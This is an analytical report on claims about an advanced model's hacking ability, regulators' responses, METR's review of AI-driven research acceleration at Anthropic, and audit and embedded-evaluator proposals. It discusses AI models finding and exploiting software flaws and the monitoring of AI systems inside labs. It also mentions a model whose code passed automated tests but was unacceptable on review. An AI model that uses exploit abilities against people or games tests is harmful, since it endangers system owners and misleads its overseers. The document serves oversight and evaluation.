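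Past experience is a poor guide when a new tool removes an obstacle people have learned to expect. Computer Weekly reported on a study of criminal forums from late 2022 to the end of 2025, presented by Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh. It found that most members lacked the basic skills to use AI effectively for crime. But the study ended before Mythos Preview, and the unnamed researcher cited by Reuters thought the new model took less skill to use. A similar argument for discounting the risk would have worked for GPT-2, since propagandists could already hire people to write, but it would have become less reliable as later models wrote better and more cheaply.

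Years of defending networks help someone judge what a criminal will do with an exploit, but not whether a laboratory's research will double in speed. By November, the debate had moved to whether AI was speeding up its own development. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year.

### Trusting people with access

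Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Bloomberg that the team knew within hours that Mythos Preview was different. Grieco, Beaumont and Reuters' unnamed researcher did not share his stake in Anthropic's success, though Cisco benefited from being a partner. All of them reported an improvement, and their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among people who read the same system card, because AISI and Cisco tried the model on different systems.

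Former officials, security experts and regulators disagreed about how much the improvement mattered. A user can see that a model finds software flaws without knowing whether criminals will get a similar model, how fast software makers will respond or what an older model would have found with the same budget. Similarly, the outside partners who studied OpenAI's GPT-2 before its full release in 2019 could test how convincing people found its text, but could not predict how many people would misuse it.

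Later reports from governments also leave out the details needed to measure a jump in capability. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that a US official had described flaws Mythos found when government staff tested their own classified systems. The result is a reason to take the model seriously, because attackers work hard to enter such systems, but skilled human testers find flaws in protected systems too. To measure a jump, the official would have to say how many flaws the model found, how serious they were, and how many a human team or an older model had missed.

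Secrecy makes such claims hard to challenge. At a conference in May, Dan Richard, a senior technology official at the CIA, called models like Mythos a "reflection point" that agencies with sensitive information should take seriously, according to Defense One's *AI-powered cyber effects are 'moving so fast, it’s scary'* (2026). Richard may have known more than he could say, but listeners can't tell whether he did, so his statement deserves little more weight than the public evidence behind it.

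### What regulators did before the facts were settled

Finance officials acted first. Within days of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about cyber risk. Thezvi welcomed the meeting but thought Bessent and Powell had invited the wrong executives. In Britain, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey warned of risks to the whole financial system. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority were assessing the risks in May and planned to brief the largest banks, insurers and exchanges.

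The British government also sent businesses an open letter, which cited AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was better at attacks than any model it had assessed. Much of the letter's advice repeated earlier guidance to install updates, monitor networks and prepare for an attack. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed Anthropic's published material and acknowledged that the model was unavailable for independent testing. The centre still called the restricted release responsible and judged that defenders had the advantage.

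The Irish centre added that there was no indication that attackers had a comparable ability. That fairly described its information, but Anthropic's technical papers couldn't show what criminals had. On May 11, Google announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to find an unknown software flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. One flaw doesn't show that the group's tools were comparable to Mythos Preview, but it weakens the centre's reassurance.

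CISA, the federal agency best placed to advise on the threat, was short of staff and at first lacked access to Mythos. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration had cut the agency's money and staff over the past year. National cyber director Sean Cairncross was leading the response, and the White House had held calls with heads of technology companies. Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, warned that such calls are usually a waste of time unless staff turn them into policy and check it with the people who run the systems.

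A week later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, though some other agencies did. Anthropic had briefed CISA, so the agency was fairly well informed about the model but couldn't test it. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA lacked the "bench strength" to explain the threat to policymakers as it normally would. CISA had full access by June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), but the White House still hadn't set clear rules for using it.

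By early May, the White House was also weighing rules on how companies release new models after safety testing, a much stronger measure. Later that month, an official told Reuters that the White House was talking with AI companies about wider use of their technology. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the alliance called on organisations and society as a whole to respond.

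### When to act on an unproven claim

Officials can't always wait for proof, and a simple rule shows when they shouldn't. Let $C$ be the cost of a precaution, $L$ the loss it would prevent and $p$ the probability of that loss without it. Acting costs $C$ for certain. Doing nothing costs $pL$ on average. Acting is therefore cheaper if

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a bank would lose $100 million in a major attack. The chance of one this year is 5% if criminals' tools stay as they are and 15% if criminals get tools as good as Anthropic describes. If $q$ is the probability that they do, the overall chance of an attack is

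$$p=0.05+0.10\,q$$

The table shows three precautions, each of which would prevent the attack completely. All the numbers are invented.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of attack that justifies it | What the bank has to believe about $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install updates faster | $2 million | Above 2% | Nothing, because the chance is already 5% |
| Replace old systems | $10 million | Above 10% | Above 50% |
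| Rebuild the whole network | $20 million | Above 20% | No value is high enough |

The bank should install updates faster even if Anthropic made up all its claims, so people who disagreed about Mythos Preview could still agree about defence. Schneier, Martin and Albergotti all wanted organisations to improve their security, and the old advice repeated in the British letter did not depend on how good the model was. The dispute does matter for the $10 million decision, and similarly for a government choosing between a meeting with banks, which costs almost nothing, and rules that delay every new model.

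The rule leads to bad decisions if the precaution doesn't fully work. If faster updates prevent only a quarter of the expected loss, the chance of attack needed to justify them rises from 2% to 8%. The bank then needs to believe that $q$ is above 30%, so Anthropic's claim matters again.

It also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the bank thinks $q$ is 60%, which puts the chance of attack at 11% and favours replacing the old systems now. If a test in one month will settle whether criminals have the better tools, the bank could wait and replace the systems only if they do. The average costs, in millions of dollars, are:

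- Replacing now: 10.
- Never replacing: 11.
- Waiting a month: $0.6\times(10+1.25)+0.4\times5=8.75$.

The 1.25 is the expected loss during the month of waiting, assuming the yearly risk of 15% is spread evenly. Waiting is the best choice here, although the simple rule favoured acting. That changes if criminals with the better tools have more than about a 3.3% chance of succeeding in that month. Early tests by a body like AISI are therefore valuable even when they can't answer every question.

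Very large losses cause a different problem. If a failure of the financial system would cost $1 trillion, a $1 billion precaution is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. Nobody can tell from a system card whether the probability is 0.05% or 0.2%, so the decision depends on a guess. Anyone who describes a large enough disaster could also use the rule to justify almost any precaution.

Release rules are harder still, because delaying a more capable model does more harm. A better model is more dangerous in the hands of criminals, but also more useful to hospitals and utilities that need to find flaws in their own systems. Evidence that raises $p$ therefore also raises $C$, the harm from delay, which changes the threshold. The people harmed by a delay may not be the people it protects, and the formula doesn't show how to weigh one group against the other.

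### Rating sources and stating confidence

Intelligence agencies face the same problem of judging claims they can't check, and two of their standards would have made the public discussion clearer.

NATO militaries rate a source separately from its information. The source gets a letter from A (reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge its reliability. The information gets a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge its truth. A mistake passed on by a trusted person might therefore be rated A5, while a report from a source with a poor record would be E1 if others confirmed it. The sceptics' argument about incentives affects the letter, but it shouldn't change the number once outside programmers have confirmed and fixed a flaw.

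Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires US intelligence analysts to state likelihood separately from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate are. An estimated success rate of 50% deserves more confidence after 1,000 attempts than after 10, because further attempts are likely to change it much less.

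Goldstein wrote in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that there was "no question" that the technology was profoundly dangerous. This statement doesn't indicate how likely serious harm is, or whether Goldstein's certainty comes from tests, Anthropic's documents or a general view of AI.

Walden, for example, claimed that Mythos Preview succeeded in creating exploits on the first attempt 83% of the time. Another analyst might choose somewhat different ratings.

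Walden's reliability rating as a source is B (usually reliable). She held a senior cybersecurity post and had no obvious reason to misreport the figure, but she was passing on information that probably came from Anthropic, which had an interest in the figure.

**The information rates a 4, for doubtful.** The figure is almost certainly the CyberGym score of 83.1% that Newport also cited. That test requires only a crash. Security researchers sometimes call such a crash a proof of concept, which may be why the score was described as "exploit creation". The narrower claim that the model scored 83.1% on CyberGym would rate a 2, for probably true.

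**Likelihood.** It is very unlikely that Mythos Preview can write a working exploit on the first attempt for 83% of software flaws.

Confidence in that judgment is moderate. Many flaws are hard or impossible to turn into a working exploit, but the published exploit tests cover only a few kinds of software. Testers could raise confidence by picking several hundred known flaws at random, giving the model one attempt at each and counting the exploits that work.

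## METR's assessment from inside Anthropic

METR assessed Anthropic's claims about automated research three times in 2026, with access to some of the company's private evidence. The first assessment covered a February report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with it.

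The small staff survey that Anthropic relied on was part of the problem. Besides the faults in its size and wording, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", so it treated the result as zero "yes" answers out of 20 rather than at most one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could take it over completely. It advised the company to publish evidence that would show such a speedup early.

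METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It had found in its own tests that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any of them. Readers of the February report could not have reached that view from Anthropic's evidence, much of which they couldn't see. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied substantially on private research tests and private monitoring for signs of acceleration, as well as the survey.

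### Eleven weeks of access

Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff looked for the kind of acceleration that the February report had left out. They saw test scores for unreleased models, computing figures, Anthropic's forecasts for future models and records of how efficient its training methods had become. They also saw headcounts, notes on which staff had produced which advances, spending on AI agents and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. About 15 interviews provided further information.

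METR called this access unprecedented, but it had limits. Anthropic and METR had agreed the scope of the interviews beforehand and excluded the most sensitive topics. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data. METR described its supply of information as "relatively narrow" in a passage quoted by The Indian Express. Two Anthropic researchers did much of the work of collecting and analysing data and commenting on METR's drafts of the argument. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than they did about measuring acceleration. But a reviewer who depends on two people for data can miss whatever they have overlooked, even if both are honest.

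The METR team had not expected to find much. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, the team reasoned that a company would probably have to increase its other inputs a great deal to speed up much, because returns diminish and so much progress depends on larger training runs.

### About twice the earlier rate

METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, the company gained as much in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version gave a ratio of around two.

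The interval excludes 1, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the steeper line, but it is still unclear whether the rate of progress has doubled. Treating the interval as a probability distribution with a median of 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2.

Most of the METR staff on the project also made a judgment separate from that calculation. They thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it allows for problems that refitting the same scores can't reveal, such as an index that measures the wrong things. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions that the team did not agree on everything. The team limited its claim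 to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a clear way to mark the result.

### What the unreleased models added

Three of the scores belong to models the public has never used, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Before the calculation included them, the ratio was about 1.7, a figure thezvi traces to the system card for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models.

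The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the interval, but it is weak evidence that the slope had changed. Suppose the slope never changed and Mythos Preview was a lasting jump, six months after the point where METR places the bend. Later models would then sit on a line parallel to the old one. If releases are evenly spaced, a bent line fitted to those scores would give almost the same ratio after twelve months as after nine, and the ratio would fall after that. The new models should therefore have left the estimate almost unchanged, but they raised it.

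The philosopher Toby Ord offered the best-known alternative reading. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord estimated that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Figures that Anthropic published in April allow a rough comparison of the two readings. The old slope was then about 13.6 points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, Anthropic's models would be 12.2 points above the old line after a year. At 1.4 times, they would be only 5.4 points above it, so reaching the same level would also require a jump of 6.8 points.

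| Reading | Lead over the old line in April 2026 | Lead in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of 1.9, no jump | 6.1 points | 12.2 points |
| Slope of 1.4, with a jump in April | 9.5 points | 12.2 points |

Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its trend, which is much closer to the figure expected without a jump. But the comparison is weak evidence because Mythos Preview's score had wide error bars. Anthropic also fitted its trend line partly to two models from after October 2025, which would make the line too steep and Mythos Preview's lead too small.

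Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered Ord differently. He pointed out that the line of test scores was the part of the evidence that Anthropic had let METR publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is fair to METR but gives outsiders nothing more to examine, so anyone limited to public evidence should treat 1.4 as a real possibility.

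### How METR ruled out training compute

A company that trains its models with ever more computing power will see steady progress from that alone. For compute to make progress *faster*, its growth has to speed up. Let $w$ be the share of earlier progress that came from larger training runs, and let $m$ be the factor by which the growth rate of training compute increased, measured on a logarithmic scale. If nothing else changed, the slope ratio is

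$$1+w\,(m-1)$$

Suppose training compute had been growing threefold a year and supplied half of all progress. A ratio of 1.9 then requires $m=2.8$, so compute would have to grow by $3^{2.8}$, or about 22-fold, a year. If compute had supplied only a third of progress, it would have to grow about 58-fold a year. Growth that fast would be obvious to anyone with the company's figures.

METR had the figures and divided the acceleration between compute, data and better algorithms. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster in a way that could explain the change. The figures are not public, but this is one of METR's safer findings because it is based on comparing two growth rates rather than on anyone's memory or beliefs.

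The finding doesn't rule out computing power as the cause. Researchers also use chips for experiments, and a faster supply of chips would speed up the search for better algorithms. METR made no similar statement about experiments in its summary. It wrote only that it didn't expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months.

### How METR credited AI with most of the speed-up

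METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Most of the reasoning behind the number is secret. The public part is largely an argument by elimination. METR had excluded training compute. A burst of hiring, a new store of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted a year. AI was the remaining candidate whose contribution should keep growing.

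The timing fits, because the steeper line starts around October 2025, when Claude had become good enough to write code for hours without help. Researchers told METR that their areas had sped up. One said people were finding promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". By Anthropic's own count, the share of research that Claude leads, under human supervision, rose from almost nothing early in the year to about a quarter by August.

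None of this is strong evidence on its own. Many things changed at Anthropic in late 2025, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role at that stage. This agrees with Anthropic's account in April, which credited human researchers with the advances behind Mythos Preview. The 80% therefore describes the most recent months, not the whole year. The argument by elimination also depends on considering every plausible cause, and outsiders can't see the whole list.

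METR found that staff mostly used AI as an assistant, though some reported early "signs of life" for more independent work. ETV Bharat quotes the assessment as saying that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training.

The assessment's most dramatic number deserves the least attention. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what people had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The answers came from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service, and METR's trials had already shown that developers badly misjudge their own speed. A single high answer can also distort an average; if nine people answer 4 and one answers 84, the mean is 12.

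The figure is also hard to reconcile with METR's other results. By the formula used earlier for research labour and computing power, a true 12-fold gain would make overall progress almost three times as fast, which is above the top of the statistical interval. The 12-fold figure is also several times what Kwa inferred from the amount of code that staff merged. The increase since Mythos 5 may be more informative than the level, because people answering similar questions probably exaggerate by similar amounts. This applies only if the same sort of people answered both times.

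### Less than a factor of two

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed. It had become less confident in that second judgment because its research tests were saturating.

Rodriguez quotes the public statement as describing an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR ran Anthropic's private numbers and got 1.97, so the statement was literally true. But it was also consistent with 1.1, and a reader reassured by it would have badly misjudged how close the company was to its own threshold. METR, which had read both the public and private versions, judged that the public one understated the acceleration overall.

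The gap between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless as a measurement, since the uncertainty is many times larger. It mattered because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as the example of a dramatic acceleration. The company's published position moved quickly over the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Faster, but less than twice as fast |
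| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| November 2 | Amended share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold |
| November 10 | Prospectus, amended again | It has met the threshold |

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based its November 10 decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current models. One day earlier, the company had called its assessment of Mythos 5.2 "uncertain". Zinner argues that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

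Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* explains that the policy's threshold applies when specialists observe or anticipate a doubling. Anthropic could therefore cross it without a measured ratio of 2.

METR's central numbers imply that AI had not quite doubled the pace of progress yet. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, or 1.8 times if the overall ratio is 2. For AI alone to double the pace, the overall ratio would have to be 2.25, which is well inside METR's range. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the findings alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She may be right, but the evidence doesn't prove it, and Anthropic avoids the question by relying on expected models.

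The kind of document matters when weighing Anthropic's change of position. Companies tend to list risks generously in a prospectus because investors can sue over an omitted danger. A system card brings no comparable penalty for omissions, so the November 10 statement may partly reflect legal caution. But Anthropic gained nothing obvious on the safety side by declaring the threshold met, since doing so calls for expensive precautions: security that could stop the best-resourced hackers, and close monitoring of what AI systems do inside the company's own research.

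### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and say whether its findings depended on it. It was also free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the removed material was so sensitive that METR had difficulty describing what was missing.

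Under these terms, Anthropic could not force METR to publish a conclusion it didn't hold or to hide the fact that evidence was missing. But the terms don't let readers repeat METR's reasoning, and METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

Some of the findings require more trust from readers than others. The 1.9 is the easiest to examine, because METR published the trend with the internal models marked on it, and critics such as Ord can fit their own lines. They still can't check the private benchmarks behind each score. Readers have to take METR's word for the exclusion of training compute. For the 80%, they have to rely on a few interview remarks, the timing and Anthropic's own count of the work that Claude leads. The forecast that no bottleneck would bind within 12 months is the hardest to assess, because Anthropic removed the analysis of the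 individual bottlenecks. METR itself had little confidence in this forecast, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

The secret evidence was also inconclusive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. A second team with the same documents might have reached a noticeably different figure, particularly for the share due to AI.

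Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat printed. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that the details were commercially sensitive, and that explaining what was driving the speed-up might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off that the company was still weighing, and thought that Anthropic had made the right decision.

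The argument about a roadmap is reasonable for training methods. If a particular change to reinforcement learning had doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing it would help every competitor. The argument is less convincing for results that reveal no method, such as the more detailed estimates of how much progress had accelerated that the removals kept METR from giving. It also doesn't justify withholding the full report from people who don't build AI. thezvi would have preferred fewer removals but thought the report was worth having despite them, and supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version.

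Other critics objected to the company's conduct more than to its secrecy. They said the company contradicted itself by claiming to champion caution while speeding towards a threshold that many people consider dangerous. That complaint doesn't bear on whether the 1.9 is correct, but it gives outsiders a reason to want evidence that the company didn't select.

### Easy marking and a slow start

The AECI consists mostly of tasks whose answers a computer can check, and companies can train for such tasks directly. METR listed this as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration, and it was unsure how far its finding applied to less well-specified work.

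The same narrowness can hide progress. METR observed that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated the growth in AI's effects outside the laboratory. Rodriguez gives METR's example of mathematics, where the rise in test scores has not sped up much even though AI has begun to help solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A test made up mostly of problems AI can already solve cannot measure that progress.

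A slope ratio can also be high because the earlier period was slow. METR thought that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually low, in which case the company has partly returned to normal instead of speeding up. The size of the correction depends on what counts as normal:

- If the normal rate was a fifth higher than Anthropic's actual early rate, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.
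- If the normal rate was a third higher, the ratio falls to about 1.4.

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with those of other companies. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its early models were less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the finding with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but in the end he was convinced.

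METR also named ways it could be too cautious. Some growth rates had risen further in the latest data, and progress could speed up again if AI takes over more of the research. An average since October 2025 would lag behind such a change. For example, if the ratio was 1.4 for the first six months and 2.4 for the next six, the average would be 1.9, but the ratio that matters for the next model would be 2.4. Nobody can establish such a change from three recent models, for the same reason that nobody could tell a jump from a faster trend in April.

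### How independent METR is

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that it receives access and free use of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The free tokens are probably a minor influence. Access matters much more, because METR can't do this kind of work without it and the company decides whether to invite METR back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had singled METR out in September as a suitable organisation to place evaluators inside AI companies, so METR had a continuing relationship to protect while it was still writing its assessment.

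METR has reached conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic, though a reviewer in its position might be expected to go easy on the company. In May it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it published its judgment that the company's August report understated the acceleration.

It is less clear which result Anthropic would have preferred from the autumn assessment. A doubling would alarm people who worry about losing control of AI, but it would also attract prospective investors, and Anthropic was about to go public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), whose blog is cited here as thezvi, concluded from the prospectus that the core of the business plan was to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if that plan failed. A company with that plan benefits from outside confirmation that it is working.

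This doesn't suggest that METR shaped its findings to suit investors. Its staff had expected little acceleration, so their conclusion contradicted their own prediction. The greater danger is that Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, supplied most of the data. Even an honest reviewer can be misled in that position, and the refused requests and excluded interview topics could have misled METR without its knowing.

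### Anthropic's promised analysis

On November 5, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress "in the coming weeks". It would cover where the company stood against its scaling policy and what new safety and security measures it was taking. The prospectus amendment of November 10 stated in one sentence where the company stood against the policy, but did not include the analysis behind that conclusion. Rodriguez, who was finishing her article as the filing appeared, found that all Anthropic had said about its next steps was that it was evaluating the implications.

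Such an analysis would be useful only if it answered the objections that METR's public version leaves open. Anthropic could publish the slope with and without an allowance for a jump at Mythos Preview. It could also report its computing power for experiments as a ratio to an earlier year's, which would not reveal its methods. An analysis that only repeated the 1.9 figure would add little, because METR calculated it from Anthropic's scores.

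### Embedded evaluators and audit rules

In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside the leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he supported giving evaluators the kind of access employees have. McCandlish said Amodei's proposal was separate from METR's assessment, which began earlier, but thought the assessment showed why the proposal was a good idea. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a commitment to accept embedded evaluators and a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does.

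Permanent access would fix some weaknesses of an 11-week visit. An evaluator who works in the building can read results as they arrive, talk to researchers the company didn't handpick, and notice when the company stops collecting an awkward statistic. METR's views on bottlenecks changed, which suggests that more time would have improved its answers. An evaluator could also record predictions about the next model before the company trains it, which would test an explanation far better than fitting a line afterwards.

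Embedding an evaluator may not leave the public better informed if Anthropic can remove whatever it likes from the evaluator's reports. Someone who spends years among a company's staff may also come to share their assumptions. And a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, most easily when the findings become inconvenient.

An audit law could address those points by giving a reviewer a right to specified data, a fixed schedule, and a duty to deliver the unedited report to a public authority that keeps it confidential. Under such a law, Anthropic could have protected its methods from competitors without withholding the evidence from government. In the United States, the Trump administration has instead encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

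The rules would have to cover models that a company uses but doesn't sell, since the strongest evidence of acceleration came from three such models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its scaling policy contains nothing binding on internal use. Calvin also criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He said it had good provisions, but thought it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the one it was based on, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

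An AI auditor would also need agreed standards like those financial auditors use. Investors rarely see the evidence behind an audit of a company's accounts, but accounting standards define what counts as revenue and when to record it. No such standard exists for judging a claim that AI progress has doubled. It would have to fix the baseline years, the benchmarks and the treatment of one-off jumps before anyone saw the results. With Anthropic's scores, changing only how the jump at Mythos is treated moves the answer from 1.9 to 1.4.

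## Comparison with other companies' data and with everyday work

If AI is speeding up AI research in general, the effect should appear at companies other than Anthropic. Researchers at OpenAI and Google also use their companies' own strong coding agents, which are models that work through a programming task by themselves. Benchmark scores at those companies should have started rising faster too, and researchers' everyday work should show a change. METR's ratio of 1.9 describes only Anthropic, so a different result elsewhere wouldn't prove it wrong, but it would limit how far the ratio generalises.

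### Scores across the industry

The public frontier showed no doubling in its pace of improvement through the end of summer 2026. Epoch AI's latest all-company trend, from early September, is a straight line rising 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. Models without reasoning had gained only 6 points a year. If the frontier had doubled its pace in October 2025, when METR places the bend at Anthropic, the best public model would have been about 13 points above the old line eleven months later. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for single models are mostly a few points wide, so a gap of that size would be hard to miss. A 20% speed-up would have added less than 3 points, which could easily go unnoticed in the same data.

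In November, OpenAI released figures from its own version of the index, which mixes public benchmarks with tests the company developed. Its models had gained 16.4 points a year on that index since August 2025, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. OpenAI compared this with Epoch AI's 14 points a year, a ratio of about 1.2. Mother Jones contrasted this small increase with METR's finding of a doubling at Anthropic.

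The two ratios measure different things. METR divided Anthropic's recent slope by its earlier slope on a single index. OpenAI's comparison sets one company against the whole industry, uses two different mixes of tests, and covers overlapping periods. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its own version of the index than on the original. A constant difference wouldn't change the slope, but if the difference has grown since 2025, 16.4 is too high.

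A fairer comparison would use OpenAI's own earlier pace. On the public index, its score rose from 137 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, or nearly 15 points a year. That puts the ratio at about 1.1. Epoch AI's interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, so the earlier pace could have been from 13 to 19 points a year. OpenAI may not have accelerated on this measure, and a doubling looks very unlikely.

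The choice of starting year matters more. Epoch AI found that the frontier's rate of progress had already risen by 90% in April 2024. If the rate after that rise was 14 points a year, it was about 7 before, and OpenAI's 16.4 is more than double that. METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so it lies almost entirely after the industry's change. Either Anthropic sped up a second time, or it went through the earlier change later than its competitors.

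OpenAI's average could also hide a recent speed-up. METR (2026) pointed out in July that measures of research output lag, because an improvement shows up only once a company has built it into a model. Suppose OpenAI progressed at 14 points a year from August 2025 and then doubled its pace for the last two and a half months of a 15-month period. The average would be about 16.4, which is what OpenAI reported. Its interruptions over the summer explain much less. After a security incident in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks, or about 3% of the period, on the models it meant to release.

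OpenAI has published one other series, for perplexity, which shows a sharper change. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Companies can measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. They began to improve with GPT-5.3, had improved a great deal by GPT-6.2, and were better still for an unreleased model. thezvi reads this as further evidence of acceleration.

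Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little fresh text to test on. Perplexity also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from that later training. If pretraining is improving again and later training is still producing gains at its old pace, OpenAI's index should soon become clearly steeper. If it doesn't, either the gains from later training have slowed or perplexity is a poor guide to what models can do.

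### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, also covers work outside benchmarks. It gives the share of researchers' real requests that coding agents completed without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of requests to launch a training run. Their success rate was 29% for building environments to train and test models, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

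These are estimates, since nobody checked every request by hand. OpenAI described its method in a September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same main title as the November update. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would probably take, then had an AI classifier judge whether the agent had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. According to Ramez Naam, OpenAI changed the method for the November update, so the figures in the two reports don't form one series.

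Leaving out uncertain cases can skew the measured success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier can judge 60 of 100 tasks and finds that 46% of those succeeded. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28%, if all the others failed, to 68%, if they all succeeded. The trend is still informative if the uncertain share and its success rate stay about the same, but outsiders can't know whether they do unless OpenAI publishes both.

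A classifier can also count plausible work as finished. OpenAI's researchers say that assignments that look complete may contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct. METR (2025) found a similar problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model passed the programmers' automated tests on 38% of a set of software tasks, but when METR's staff read 15 of its changes, they found none that a project could accept without further changes. That model is now old, and OpenAI's classifier may be stricter than a set of automated tests, so the result can't be used to correct figures from 2026.

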